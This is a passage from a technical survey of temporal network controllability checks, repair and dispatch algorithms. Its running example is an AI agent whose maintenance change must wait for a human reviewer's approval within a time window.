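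To check such networks, *Agile Controllability of Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty and Oracles* (Eder, Posenato and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth rule to a set of three for the dynamic test. If a step X must come before an uncertain event C and there is no oracle, one time for X has to suit every possible time of C, and the usual rules for C's shortest and longest durations apply. With the oracle, X can have a different time for each possible time of C, so the algorithm skips those rules for X and C and instead requires that the oracle come no later than X.

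That new constraint can cause a conflict of its own, for example if X has to happen before the oracle can. So the algorithm sometimes has to try both options:

- If the allowed range for X relative to C is narrower than the variation in C, X needs the oracle. The booking is such a case, with a range of 15 minutes against a variation of 20.
- If the range is wider, the algorithm first tries to do without the oracle. If this leads to a negative cycle, it goes back and tries again with the oracle.

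Each choice can change the limits on other steps, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. *Introducing Agile Controllability in Temporal Business Processes* (Posenato, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2024) avoids backtracking by labelling each derived limit with the choices it depends on, but the number of labels can also grow exponentially. A fast method for all such networks is unlikely to exist, because testing even weak controllability, the special case in which oracles reveal every duration at the start, is coNP-complete.

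Both groups tested their programs on 30 random networks, each with 30 timepoints, five contingent links and two oracles. Eder and colleagues got the correct answer for every network, in under three seconds on average, and Posenato and colleagues also needed about three seconds. That is slow for 30 timepoints, since the dynamic test can handle networks with thousands. It is fast enough to check a single maintenance plan before the night begins, but a planner comparing hundreds of candidate plans would need a faster program.

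## When the person's answer changes the rest of the plan

An STNU represents when the reviewer answers but not what she decides. In the maintenance plan so far, she always approves and the agent then commits the change. Now suppose the preparation leaves the system half changed, so the agent has to restore the old state if she refuses. This rollback takes 10 to 20 minutes and has to end by minute 85, when staff start work.

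If she approves, the plan still works, because her answer comes by minute 70 and the slot closes at minute 75. But if she refuses at minute 70, the rollback can last until minute 90. The loop from the start through the end of the rollback, the reply, the request and the end of the preparation has nonzero weights of 85, −20, −30 and −40, which add up to −5. The agent already asks as early as it can, so no strategy works.

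The plan is therefore controllable only if the designer assumes the reviewer will approve. She can approve until minute 75, but she has to refuse by minute 65 to be sure that the rollback ends in time. Between those two deadlines, her only safe answer is to let the agent go ahead.

### Labels on steps and limits

A *conditional simple temporal network*, or CSTN, adds yes-or-no facts to an STN. Each fact is a *proposition*, such as p for "the reviewer approves", and the agent learns whether it is true at its *observation timepoint*. Timepoints and constraints can carry a *label*, such as "p" or "not p", and apply only if the label turns out to be true. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi, 2012) adds contingent links to CSTNs in order to model medical and business processes. The result is a *conditional simple temporal network with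 uncertainty*, or CSTNU.

A proposition has only two values, so a reviewer who can also answer "revise and resubmit" needs a second one. Let q mean "she asks for a revision", which the agent looks at only if p is false. Suppose a revision takes 5 to 10 minutes and the second review 5 to 30, like the first:

| Answer | Label | What the agent does next | Slowest finish | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
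| Approve | p | commits the change | minute 70 | minute 75 |
| Revise and resubmit | not p, and q | revises, asks again and commits if she agrees | minute 110 | minute 75 |
| Refuse | not p, and not q | rolls the system back | minute 90 | minute 85 |

The revision misses its deadline by 35 minutes even if the second answer is yes. A sensible agent would revise only if enough time remained and otherwise roll back. A CSTNU can't express that rule, because the outside world sets every proposition and the agent chooses only times. Researchers have defined other networks in which the agent can also make such decisions. A simpler solution is to treat "revise" as a refusal for tonight, followed by a new request on another night. The rollback then has the label "not p", and q affects only what happens the next day.

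The labels also prevent an agent from committing without having seen the answer, which the variable-delay test allowed. Hunsberger and colleagues require any step with the label p to come after the observation of p. If the commit step has this label and p is observed when the answer is delivered, the agent can't commit before it has read a yes.

A *scenario* assigns true or false to every proposition. A CSTNU is dynamically controllable if the agent has a dynamic strategy, which may now react to answers as well as durations, that meets every applicable limit in all scenarios and for all durations. In a medical example from Hunsberger and colleagues, a patient receives either clot-dissolving drugs, which take 80 to 90 minutes, or an artery-opening procedure, which takes 25 to 45 minutes. The plan works only if a later decision point lasts 32 to 42 minutes after the drugs, or 1 to 31 minutes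 after the procedure. No single duration works for both treatments, but by then the agent knows which one the patient had.

### Why checking each answer separately isn't enough

A designer could find the conflict over the rollback by fixing the answer as "no" and running the ordinary dynamic test on the refusal branch alone. Other conflicts appear only when the agent has to act before it receives the answer.

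Suppose the company stops taking orders at some point every night to make a backup. If the reviewer approves the change, this freeze must start (at time F) no later than the request (at time Q), because she judged the data as it stood then. If she refuses, the freeze must start no earlier than her reply (at time R), because otherwise the company would have lost orders needlessly. The constraints are F − Q ≤ 0, labeled p, and R − F ≤ 0, labeled "not p".

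If the agent knew she would approve, it could start the freeze when it sends the request, and if it knew she would refuse, it could wait for her reply. But it has to choose when it sends the request, at least five minutes before it learns her answer, and either choice may be wrong.

*Label propagation* finds this conflict by combining edges, as in an STN, and giving each combined edge the labels of both its parts. If those labels contradict each other, the algorithm discards the edge, because no scenario contains both constraints. Here the edges from Q to F (0, label p), from F to R (0, label "not p") and from R to Q (−5, no label) form a loop that adds up to −5. The loop has both p and "not p" among its labels, so at first it does not count as a conflict.

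Another rule removes labels the agent can't use. If a limit forces the agent to take a step before it can observe p, the agent must obey that limit whether p is true or false. The freeze is such a step, because F − Q ≤ 0 puts it at least five minutes before the reply. The algorithm therefore deletes the label p from this constraint. The only label left on the loop is "not p", so the loop is a real negative cycle in every scenario where she refuses.

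Hunsberger and colleagues proved that these rules are valid but did not yet have enough of them to detect every conflict. In *Conditional Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty and Resources* (2019), Combi, Posenato and colleagues credit Hunsberger and Posenato with a complete propagation algorithm in 2018. The number of labels can still become a problem, because the algorithm may need separate limits for many of them. A label can include each proposition as true, include it as false or leave it out, so ten propositions allow 59,049 labels.

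### One reviewer and two requests

Suppose two changes are due on the same night. Each change takes 20 to 40 minutes to prepare, and its request has to follow within 15 minutes of the preparation ending. The changes are small, so a reviewer answers in 5 to 10 minutes. With a reviewer for each change, the plan is a plain STNU and passes the dynamic test easily.

With one reviewer for both, the agent has to hold back one request until she has answered the other. If Q₁ and R₁ are the request and reply for one change and Q₂ and R₂ those for the other, the rule is

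R₁ − Q₂ ≤ 0 or R₂ − Q₁ ≤ 0.

A constraint that offers alternatives is a *disjunction*, and an STNU with such constraints is a *disjunctive temporal network with uncertainty*, or DTNU. In *Sound and Complete Algorithms for Checking the Dynamic Controllability of Temporal Networks*, Cimatti, Hunsberger and colleagues use a DTNU to model a hospital's emergency room. A heart examination of 5 to 20 minutes and a neurological examination of 5 to 10 minutes can happen in either order but must not overlap.

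The plan is controllable if the agent asks first about whichever change is ready first, because the other request then waits at most ten minutes. Running the plain test on a fixed order won't reveal this strategy, since neither fixed order is controllable. Suppose change 1 always goes first. If its preparation takes 40 minutes and change 2's takes 20, the agent can't send the second request before minute 45, ten minutes after its limit. Putting change 2 first fails in the same way.

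Sharing a reviewer can also make a plan impossible. When a reviewer may take up to 30 minutes, as in the original plan, each change passes if it has its own reviewer. But if the changes share one reviewer and both preparations end at minute 20, the second request may have to wait until minute 50, which is past its limit of minute 35. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this, because each test assumes that the reviewer is free.

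The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of requests. Ten requests to one reviewer need 45 disjunctions, one for each pair, and have more than 3.6 million possible orders. The check must consider strategies that change the order as preparations end and replies arrive.

### Who is allowed to act

Companies often have several reviewers, with rules about who may approve what. Earlier work on business processes combined a workflow with the working hours of each role. Combi, Posenato and colleagues extend the CSTNU with a list of people for each step, the times when each person is available, and rules that depend on who carried out earlier steps. The agent must choose people as well as times, using only what it has observed so far.

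The paper's example is a return flight between Anchorage and Frankfurt. The flight back leaves 6 to 16 hours after landing. Two pilots are available, but whoever flew out has to rest for 14 hours. The agent can send the other pilot back, or use the same one if the plane leaves after that rest. Two engineers share two checks on the ground, and whoever starts one check is unavailable for the other until the first ends.

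The rule for the engineers is a shared-reviewer rule that names each reviewer. In the maintenance plan, it would let the agent send the second request to a colleague if the first reviewer is busy. This kind of rule can also bar people from approving changes they wrote, so a plan with enough reviewers may still fail if the only person free at the right time wrote the change.

### Turning the plan into a game

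Cimatti, Hunsberger and colleagues gave the first complete dynamic test for networks with conditions, disjunctions or both. They translate the network into a *timed game automaton*, a diagram of locations connected by moves, with clocks that all run at the same speed. A move may require certain clock readings and may reset a clock to zero. Some moves belong to the agent and the others to the outside world.

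For the maintenance plan, the game works as follows:

1. Every timepoint has a clock, which the game resets when the event happens. From then on, the clock shows how long ago that was.
2. The outside world may end the preparation when the clock for its start reads between 20 and 40 minutes. If it lets the clock pass 40, the agent wins at once, because the model assumes that the bounds hold.
3. When the agent reads the reviewer's answer, the outside world has one chance, at that same instant, to make p false. Otherwise p stays true.
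4. The agent wins if it reaches a goal location. The moves leading there require that every applicable step has happened and every applicable limit holds.

The network is dynamically controllable exactly when the agent can win whatever the outside world does. A program called UPPAAL-TIGA searches for a winning strategy. The search can take exponential time, but following the finished strategy takes very little computation. Cimatti and colleagues recommend the method for spacecraft and other systems with weak computers, because the strategy can be worked out in advance and sent to them.

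Combi and colleagues extended the translation to cover people and their availability. The translation takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting game is slow. UPPAAL-TIGA took 207 minutes and 28 seconds to confirm that the flight example was controllable, although the example has only five tasks, one yes-or-no condition and six people. An approval plan of similar complexity could take longer to check than to carry out. Combi and colleagues describe the 2018 propagation algorithm as more practical for networks without people, but give no running times for it.

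### Strategies that a person can write and a program can check

Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri's *Dynamic Controllability of Disjunctive Temporal Networks* represents a strategy as a short program with no loops and two main instructions. One takes a step immediately. The other waits for a condition, such as "seven minutes since the start", and has a separate continuation for each outside event that might interrupt the wait. The strategy for the two changes would first wait for either change's preparation to end, then continue with the request for that change.

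With this form, a program can check a given strategy without having to find one. It first confirms that each wait refers only to events that have already happened, so the strategy never relies on knowledge of the future. It then follows every branch, tracks all the possible clock readings there, and tests whether the branch ends with every step done and every limit kept. The time this takes is proportional to the length of the strategy. A team with its own rule for sharing a reviewer, such as "first ready, first reviewed", could have a program prove that the rule works. However, the strategy can become very long because it may need a branch for every possible order of events.

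Their algorithm for finding strategies explores those orders one step at a time. It drops an order as soon as no schedule could produce it, even if the agent controlled every duration. They tested it on 3,465 random networks of 4 to 50 timepoints, some plain and some disjunctive, with limits of ten minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory for each:

| Method | Networks solved |
|---|---|
| Best translation into a timed game automaton | 799 |
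| New algorithm without dropping impossible orders | 1,552 |
| New algorithm | 2,543 |

On some networks, the new algorithm was up to a thousand times faster than the game translation. It still failed to solve more than 900 networks, all of which had 50 or fewer timepoints. Real approval plans may behave differently from these random networks.

### How much harder the checks become

Bhargava and Williams worked out the complexity of all three tests for each kind of network. Some of their results involve *NP-complete* problems. A short certificate can prove that the answer to such a problem is yes, but every known method of solving it can take exponential time. Other results involve the classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. Σ₂ᵖ covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", and Π₂ᵖ covers "is there a response to every choice?" Computer scientists believe that the hardest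 problems in both classes are harder than NP-complete ones.

| Network | Strong | Weak | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (STNU) | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Conditional (CSTNU) | polynomial | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Disjunctive, with all alternatives for the same two timepoints | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Disjunctive, with any alternatives (DTNU) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
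| Conditional and disjunctive | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Both alternatives in "before lunch or after it" relate the same two timepoints, but the shared-reviewer rule needs a DTNU because one of its alternatives relates R₁ to Q₂ and the other relates R₂ to Q₁.

The strong test stays easy for conditional networks because a fixed timetable can't change in response to the person's answer. The timetable has to satisfy every labelled limit in case that limit applies, so Bhargava and Williams delete the labels and run the ordinary strong test.

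The complexity of the dynamic test changes most, rising from polynomial to PSPACE-complete as soon as the network has either conditions or disjunctions. Cairo and Rizzi (2016), in *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete*, explain why conditions have this effect by comparing the plan to a two-player game. One player sets x₁ to true or false, the other sets y₁, the first sets x₂, and so on. The first player wins if a given logical formula is true at the end. Deciding whether that player can always win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A good first move has to leave a good reply to every possible y₁, each of those replies has to leave another for every possible y₂, and the number of cases doubles with each turn.

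To prove that the dynamic test is at least as hard, Cairo and Rizzi translate any such game into a conditional network. The agent doesn't set any propositions, so they let it signal the value it wants for each x through which of two steps it takes. The network is built so that if the outside world picks the other value, the agent can easily keep all the remaining limits. The outside world can therefore win only if it gives the x's the values the agent signals.

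Bhargava and Williams prove the other half of the result with an algorithm that plays through one line of the game at a time. It needs little memory because it stores only the current line, which is no longer than the number of timepoints. But it may have to try exponentially many lines, and Bhargava and Williams consider it impractical. Plain STNUs avoid this search because every limit always applies, and the rules can summarize the possible futures in a small number of waits and distances. Researchers once conjectured that the dynamic test for plain STNUs was also PSPACE-complete.

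These are worst cases, and approval plans are often simpler. Ten approvals with two possible answers each give 1,024 scenarios. If any refusal ends the plan, there are only 11, because the refusal can come at any of the ten approvals or not at all.

### Simplifying a plan without hiding a refusal

Bhargava and Williams advise modellers who need the dynamic test to remove conditions and disjunctions where possible, because the test is fast only for networks without them. Removing only the uncertain durations from a conditional network would not make the test fast. When the test is used for oversight, simplifying the network should make the check stricter, so that a plan that passes is still safe.

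When different answers lead to different branches, the modeller can put all the branches into one plain STNU, as if the agent had to commit the change and roll it back on the same night. In the maintenance plan, both branches start at the reply and neither restricts the other, so the plain test finds the same five-minute conflict over the rollback. If the combined network passes, the real plan passes too, because fewer limits apply on any actual night. But this method can reject good plans, such as the medical example, whose decision point can't last both 32 to 42 minutes and 1 to 31 minutes.

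When requests share a reviewer, the modeller can allow for the time they spend in the queue instead of choosing an order. In the plan with two small changes, the agent sends each request as soon as that change is ready, and the reviewer answers them in the order they arrive. The modeller gives each answer 5 to 20 minutes instead of 5 to 10, to cover the wait behind the other request. The slowest answer comes at minute 60, and the plan passes the plain test. However, the test results may be ten minutes older when the reviewer finishes, so the designer has to decide whether the reviewer can still rely on them.

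Leaving out the refusal branch would also produce a plain STNU, but a less strict one. The maintenance plan with the rollback due at minute 85 would pass the check, even though a refusal at minute 70 would come too late to restore the system before staff start work.

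## When a plan fails the check: finding the conflict and restoring the window

A standard checking algorithm reports only that the booking plan has no safe strategy, so a designer might ask for a longer maintenance slot or a faster reviewer, neither of which would help. The failing cycle runs from the start S through the end of the preparation P, the request Q and the booking B, then back through Q and P to S. Its weights are 20, 15, −30, 30, 0 and −40, which total −5. The slot's closing time and the reviewer's half hour aren't among them, so changing either wouldn't affect the total.

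With the cycle in hand, the designer knows which limits conflict and by how much, and can look for a repair among six numbers.

### Recording the conflict during the check

*An Algorithm for Finding Negative Cycles in Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2024) introduced findSRNC, short for "find semi-reducible negative cycle". It is the RUL2021 algorithm with about a quarter more instructions, which record how it reached each result.

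RUL2021 stores only the shortest distance from a timepoint to the end of a contingent link, while findSRNC also stores the path that gives this distance. Each step adds one edge to the front of a stored path, so the program saves only the new edge and a pointer to the rest. When it adds a bypass edge, it records in a table the path that this edge replaces. It also records which contingent link interrupted the processing of which other, so it can assemble the cycle if the interruptions form a loop.

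For the booking plan, the check ends with the weights 20, 15, −30 and −10. The −10 belongs to a bypass edge and isn't a limit written into the plan, so nobody can relax it directly. The table gives the path that the edge stands for, which runs from B to Q (30), Q to P (0) and P to S (−40). Replacing the edge with this path gives the six original weights.

The path behind a bypass edge can contain other bypass edges, and the same bypass edge can appear in several places. Hunsberger had earlier found a family of networks whose only failing cycle, called a *magic loop*, has 3·2ᵏ − 2 edges for k contingent links. With three links, the loop has 22 edges, and the two labelled edges of one link appear four times each. With twenty links, it has more than three million edges.

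findSRNC never writes such a cycle out. It returns the short version and the table, which has at most one entry for each bypass edge, or nk entries for n timepoints. Hunsberger and Posenato put the extra memory at O(mk + k²n), where m is the number of constraints. The bound on the running time is the same as for RUL2021.

They ran both programs on 100 uncontrollable networks of each size from their earlier benchmark, and the running times were about equal. The cycles had fewer than nine edges on average, and between 63% and 74% of them, depending on network size, contained no bypass edges. Fully expanded, the cycles averaged 14 or 15 edges, and none repeated an edge. So although magic loops are a reason to store cycles carefully, a designer should usually be able to read a conflict directly from the output.

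### Repairing the booking plan

A repair has to raise the cycle's total from −5 to at least 0. Suppose first that the reviewer accepts test results up to 20 minutes old, instead of 15, when the agent sends the request. The weights become 20, 20, −30, 30, 0 and −40, which add up to 0. The agent can now book her at minute 10 and send the request at minute 40 every night. The results are then 20 minutes old if preparation takes 20 minutes, and new if it takes 40. Her answer comes by minute 70, before the slot closes.

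The designer can also lengthen the shortest preparation from 20 minutes to 25 by having the agent finish later on fast nights. The first weight becomes 25, and the total is again 0. The same timetable works, because the request at minute 40 now comes at most 15 minutes after the preparation ends. But the agent has to delay the tests themselves. If it finishes testing at minute 20 and only reports the end at minute 25, the network passes the check even though the reviewer receives results that are 20 minutes old.

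Two more repairs follow from the remaining weights:

| Change | Weights of the cycle | Safe strategy | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results may be 20 minutes old at the request | 20, **20**, −30, 30, 0, −40 | book at minute 10, ask at minute 40 | the reviewer may work from older evidence |
| Tests end no earlier than minute 25 | **25**, 15, −30, 30, 0, −40 | book at minute 10, ask at minute 40 | the agent idles on fast nights |
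| The agent gives up if the preparation takes more than 35 minutes | 20, 15, −30, 30, 0, **−35** | book at minute 5, ask at minute 35 | some changes wait for another night |
| The request may come 30 to 35 minutes after the booking | 20, 15, −30, **35**, 0, −40 | book at minute 5, ask at minute 35 or when the preparation ends, whichever is later | the reviewer may wait five minutes for the request |

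Reducing the notice from exactly 30 minutes to exactly 25 achieves nothing, because the weights −30 and 30 change together and still cancel.

All four repairs leave a total of 0, so there is no time to spare. If preparation took 40 minutes and the test results then reached the agent a minute late, the agent could not send them at minute 40. A designer who expects such delays needs a larger change.

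A repaired plan also needs to be checked again, since findSRNC returns one cycle and there may be others. Suppose the slot closed at minute 65. The booking plan would then also contain the earlier conflict between the slot, the longest reply and the longest preparation (65 − 30 − 40 = −5). A designer who fixed the booking by accepting older results would discover this conflict only on the second run, and might then have to negotiate for five more minutes of maintenance. Both cycles include the longest preparation, with weight −40. Limiting it to 35 minutes repairs both, since the agent can book at minute 5, ask at minute 35 and have its answer by minute 65.

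### Limits that a repair must leave alone

Some weights represent constraints that nobody can change. In their technician example, Hunsberger and Posenato tighten the limit on the whole trip from 135 minutes to 120. The longest drive and the longest repair together take 40 + 90 = 130 minutes, ten more than the limit allows. The company can raise the limit by ten minutes or cut a total of ten minutes from the maximum drive and repair times. It can't let the repair begin before the technician arrives, although that constraint is also in the cycle, with weight 0.

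The 0 in the booking cycle is similar. It keeps the agent from sending its request before the preparation ends. Raising it to 5 would remove the conflict, but the agent would then sometimes ask for approval five minutes before the test results existed.

The reviewer's own time is easier to cut by mistake, because shortening it looks like an ordinary repair. If the slot in the original plan closes at minute 65, any one of three five-minute changes would work: a later closing time, a shorter maximum for the preparation, or a shorter maximum for the reply. A program that minimizes the total change would rank them equally. If it cuts the reply from 30 minutes to 25, it makes the plan controllable by removing five minutes of the reply time that the designer wanted to certify.

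Relaxing a requirement constraint causes the same loss when people have a veto window. Suppose they must have 35 minutes to object, preparation takes 40 minutes, and the slot closes at minute 65. The plan is ten minutes short. Cutting the window to 25 minutes would make the plan fit, but people would have less time than required. A rule that protects only contingent links would not prevent this.

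The designer therefore has to say which limits the program may change. In *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation*, Yu, Williams and colleagues (2017) built a planning assistant that lets the user mark some limits as relaxable and give each a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The program finds conflicts, proposes the best repair, and lets the user object. It can loosen requirement constraints and tighten uncertain durations.

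In one of their examples, an ocean scientist had an underwater vehicle for 180 minutes and wanted to survey one site for at least 45 minutes before scanning another. The program first proposed cutting the survey to 39 minutes and extending the mission by five minutes. When the scientist refused the extension, it switched to a different second site, cutting the survey to 42.5 minutes and the scan there from 60 minutes to 57.5. When he insisted on 44 minutes for the survey, it returned to the original second site and cut the scan there from 65 minutes to 55. All three proposals shortened the observations that were the purpose of the mission, because the scientist had marked their minimum lengths as relaxable.

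The minimum review window must be a limit that the program can't change, even if that means it finds no repair. If shortening the window only carried a high penalty, the program would still shorten it whenever every other repair carried a higher one.

The reviewer's time above the guaranteed minimum can remain flexible. *Adding flexibility to uncertainty* (Posenato and Combi, 2022) uses *guarded links*, which give a step a range of durations. The executor may shrink this range before the step begins, but no one may shrink the core inside it. In the original maintenance plan, with the slot closing at minute 75, the reviewer could have up to 45 minutes, with the first 30 guaranteed. If preparation takes 20 minutes, the agent can offer all 45, but if it takes 40, the agent can offer only 35. Once the agent has sent the request, it can't shorten the time it offered.

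Finding the repair with the lowest total penalty can be much harder than checking a plan. Posenato and Combi cite a result that choosing the lowest-penalty bounds for requirement constraints is NP-hard, even when each minute carries a fixed penalty. Li, Maris and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of Repair Problems on Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (2026) that in a number of settings, repairs that adjust only the contingent bounds are no harder than the check.

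### The reviewer as a second party

An STNU treats the reviewer's response time of 5 to 30 minutes as something no one can change. But a review team can put another person on duty and offer a faster answer, or decide that the agent is asking too much.

Networks with several agents come closer to this. *Solving Dynamic Controllability Problem of Multi-Agent Plans with Uncertainty*, by Casanova, Pralet and colleagues, describes the multi-agent STNU, or MaSTNU, in which each agent controls some events and acts only on what it observes itself. Suppose one robot has to act 6 to 8 minutes after another but can't see it. A planner can tell the earlier robot to act between minutes 11 and 13 and the later one to act at minute 19, so neither has to know when the other acts. The uncertain durations still come from outside, however, and the robots have nobody to negotiate with.

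In *Introducing Interdependent Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty for Multi-Agent Temporal Planning*, Sumic, Vidal and colleagues (2024) introduced *contracts*, which are durations that one party chooses and others can only observe. The owner of a contract promises to keep the duration within its bounds, and the other parties treat it as contingent. If one party's plan fails the check, the parties can agree on narrower bounds that make every plan controllable. A contract without an owner has fixed bounds, so it can represent uncertainty that nobody can reduce.

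Their program looks for the repair that removes the fewest minutes in total. If several repairs tie, it picks the one in which the most pairs of contracts lose the same percentage of their range. In their example with three agents, two contracts each lose 20%, but a third shrinks from 25–35 time units to 33–35, losing 80%. The rule favors equal losses but doesn't limit how much a single party can lose, so it can't replace a guaranteed minimum for a reviewer.

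Sumic, Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized and Distributed Approaches for Restoring the Weak Controllability*, turned each failing cycle into an inequality over the contract bounds. One of their examples has three shared tasks in a hospital: an X-ray (5 to 10 minutes), an escort (10 to 15) and handling a second patient (10 to 20). The radiologist's plan fails by five minutes if all three tasks take their minimum times, so the minimums must rise by at least five minutes in total, to 30. The nurse's plan fails if the tasks take their maximum times, and it requires the maximums to total no more than 30. Together these limits leave no room between a task's minimum and its maximum, so any repair has to fix all three durations exactly, for example at ten minutes each, which the staff could hardly guarantee.

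On the 2024 benchmark, the new method solved 250 problems within an hour each, and the old one solved 100. In a second version, the parties exchange only the inequalities and keep the rest of their schedules private. Both papers repair plans only for weak controllability. For the dynamic test, the 2026 paper suggests repeating the check and repairing one cycle at a time.

None of this work deals with people who approve an agent's actions, but a review team's promise to answer within 30 minutes has the form of a contract. The team controls how long it takes to answer, the agent plans for any answer time within the promised bounds, and both sides can use a failing cycle to see what they need to negotiate. If a slot closes at minute 65, the longest preparation time and the longest answer time must total no more than 65 minutes.

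The comparison fails because a reviewer can't control how long it takes to understand a change, whereas a hospital service can decide how long to reserve for a task. A reviewer can keep a promise of 25 minutes by reading less carefully, and the agent's network would look the same.

The team can guard against this by modelling its own work before it agrees to new bounds. Suppose a reviewer takes up to 10 minutes to see a request and 5 to 20 minutes to study it. If the study time is a contingent link without an owner, no repair can shorten it, and the team can't promise an answer in less than 30 minutes. The inequality then limits the preparation to 35 minutes, unless the slot closes later. But if the team keeps someone on call who sees every request within 5 minutes, it can promise an answer within 25 minutes, and the reviewer still has 20 minutes to study the change.

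## Running a plan that passed, and checking again when it changes

Most checking algorithms confirm that a safe strategy exists but don't output it, so the executor can still break a limit in a plan that passed. Suppose the preparation in the maintenance plan takes 40 minutes. The agent may send its request up to 15 minutes after the preparation ends, so an executor that checks only that limit might send it at minute 50. If the reviewer takes 30 minutes, her answer arrives at minute 80, five minutes after the slot closes.

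The latest safe time for the request was minute 45, but the plan didn't include that deadline. Writing out a complete strategy in advance would avoid this mistake, though the strategy usually takes exponential space because it has to list a reaction to every combination of durations. Planners instead add the missing limits to the network before the run, so the executor can decide each step from the limits directly attached to that step. A network with all the limits this requires is called *dispatchable*.

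In *The Mathematics of Dispatchability Revisited* (2016), Morris showed that an ordinary STN is dispatchable exactly when, wherever a path connects two timepoints, some shortest path between them has all its negative edges before its non-negative ones. In the maintenance plan with the longest durations, the shortest path from the start S to the request Q runs through the commit K and the reply R, with weights 75, 0 and −30. The negative edge comes last, so the executor would have to reason backwards from events that haven't happened yet. Adding a direct edge from S to Q with weight 45 removes the problem.

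An STNU also needs waits. Morris called a network with waits dispatchable if all its projections are dispatchable STNs, and showed how to convert every dynamically controllable STNU into this form. For the maintenance plan, three additions are enough:

- The agent sends the request by minute 45.
- It holds the request until the preparation ends or 40 minutes have passed since the start.
- It holds the commit until the reply arrives or 30 minutes have passed since the request.

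### The execution loop

Hunsberger and Posenato, in *Foundations of Dispatchability for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, define an execution algorithm called RTE*. It stores an earliest and a latest time for each event that the agent controls, and repeats five steps:

1. List the *enabled* events. An event is enabled when all its negative edges and waits lead to events that have already happened. If there are none, wait for something outside the agent's control to happen.
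2. For each enabled event, take the later of its stored earliest time and the end of any wait still running.
3. Find the first deadline among the enabled events. Choose any of these events and any allowed time for it up to that deadline.
4. Watch what happens. If an outside event comes first, drop the decision. Otherwise, act at the chosen time.
5. Update the time ranges of the events directly linked to the one that just happened, and start or end any waits that depend on it.

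Suppose the preparation takes 25 minutes and the reviewer answers 12 minutes after the request. One possible run is:

| Minute | What happens | Range for the request | Range for the commit | Next decision, if nothing happens first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the preparation starts | 40 to 45, or earlier once the preparation ends | not enabled | ask at minute 40 |
| 25 | the preparation ends | 25 to 40 | not enabled | ask at minute 30 |
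| 30 | the agent asks | done | 60 to 75, or earlier once she replies | commit at minute 60 |
| 42 | she approves | done | 42 to 52 | commit at minute 42 |

The executor could have asked at any time from minute 25 to minute 40, so a team can add its own preference, such as asking early to give the reviewer more time, with no risk of breaking a limit.

Hunsberger and Posenato proved that a network is dispatchable exactly when every run of RTE* satisfies all the network's constraints, whatever the uncertain durations turn out to be. Morris had argued this only informally, without specifying the execution algorithm. The proof matches each run of RTE* with a run of a simpler executor on the STN whose uncertain durations are fixed at the values that occurred. With n timepoints, m constraints and k contingent links, a full run of RTE* takes O(m + nk log(nk)) steps.

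### A commit without an answer

At minute 30, the executor in the example decides to commit at minute 60 if nothing happens first. The theory allows this because, in the model, the reviewer always answers within 30 minutes. If she actually takes 35, the agent installs the change without her approval. Delayed messages caused a similar problem earlier, but this one occurs even if the agent sees every event instantly.

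The constraint K − R ≥ 0 doesn't prevent this, because its edge has weight 0 and RTE* delays an event only for negative edges and waits. Conversion can also delete the constraint. In the technician example, Hunsberger and Posenato show that their algorithm for shrinking networks removes the rule that the repair can't start before the technician arrives. A wait already enforces that rule as long as the drive takes at most 40 minutes.

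The papers on dispatchability don't discuss approvals, but a remedy follows from how RTE* enables events. The modeller can require the commit to come at least one second after the reply. The edge from K to R is then negative, so the commit isn't enabled until the reply arrives. The conversion can't replace this constraint with the wait, because the wait would allow both events at the same instant. If the reviewer takes too long, the agent misses the slot instead of committing without a reply. The executor must also check that the reply was yes.

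### Smaller networks, and an error in a published algorithm

The executor does more work when the network has more edges. On test networks of 500 to 2,000 timepoints, Hunsberger and Posenato found that minimal dispatchable networks had about a hundredth as many edges as those from Morris's 2014 method. RTE* also processed each event in about a hundredth of the time on the minimal networks.

Finding a minimal network requires identifying redundant limits. This is hard because a limit is redundant only if other limits enforce it for every possible duration, and the limits that enforce it for short durations may differ from those that enforce it for long ones. *Converting Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty into Minimal Equivalent Dispatchable Form* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2024) gave the first algorithm, which takes O(kn³) steps. Their *Faster Algorithm for Converting an STNU into Minimal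 Dispatchable Form*, from later that year, reduced this to O(n³).

The faster version had an error that could make it miss some of the implied limits. It relied on a single path between the starts of two uncertain steps wherever those steps occurred together, but different paths can be shortest for different durations. Hunsberger and Posenato found the error while developing a more rigorous theory of the structures involved. Tests on their standard benchmark could not have revealed it, because none of the networks they examined contained those structures in nested form.

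Two corrected algorithms appeared in 2025. The first takes O(n³ + k²n log n) steps. It was 1.5 to 2.3 times slower than the original algorithm on the standard benchmark, but much faster on networks with four nested structures. *A Better Algorithm for Converting an STNU into Minimal Dispatchable Form* presents the second, which takes O(mn + kn² + n² log n) steps.

The 2024 error probably didn't affect safety, because the algorithm uses the implied limits only to decide which edges to delete. Missing a limit should leave the network larger than necessary. By contrast, Nilsson (2015) found in *Efficient Temporal Reasoning with Uncertainty* that FastIDC, an algorithm for rechecking changed plans, sometimes accepted networks that were not dynamically controllable. A designer who relied on it could have certified a review window that the agent couldn't guarantee.

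A passed check is only as reliable as the program that ran it. For important plans, a team could require two independently written checkers to agree, and run the executor on many simulated durations. If a simulated run broke a limit, that would prove something was wrong, but even many runs without a broken limit wouldn't rule out errors. For a five-event maintenance plan, the team can also skip the minimization, because it saves almost no time and adds another program that might be wrong.

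### Why adding steps can't repair a failed plan

Agents built on language models often choose later steps only after seeing the results of earlier ones, so the plan they carry out can be longer than the plan that passed the check.

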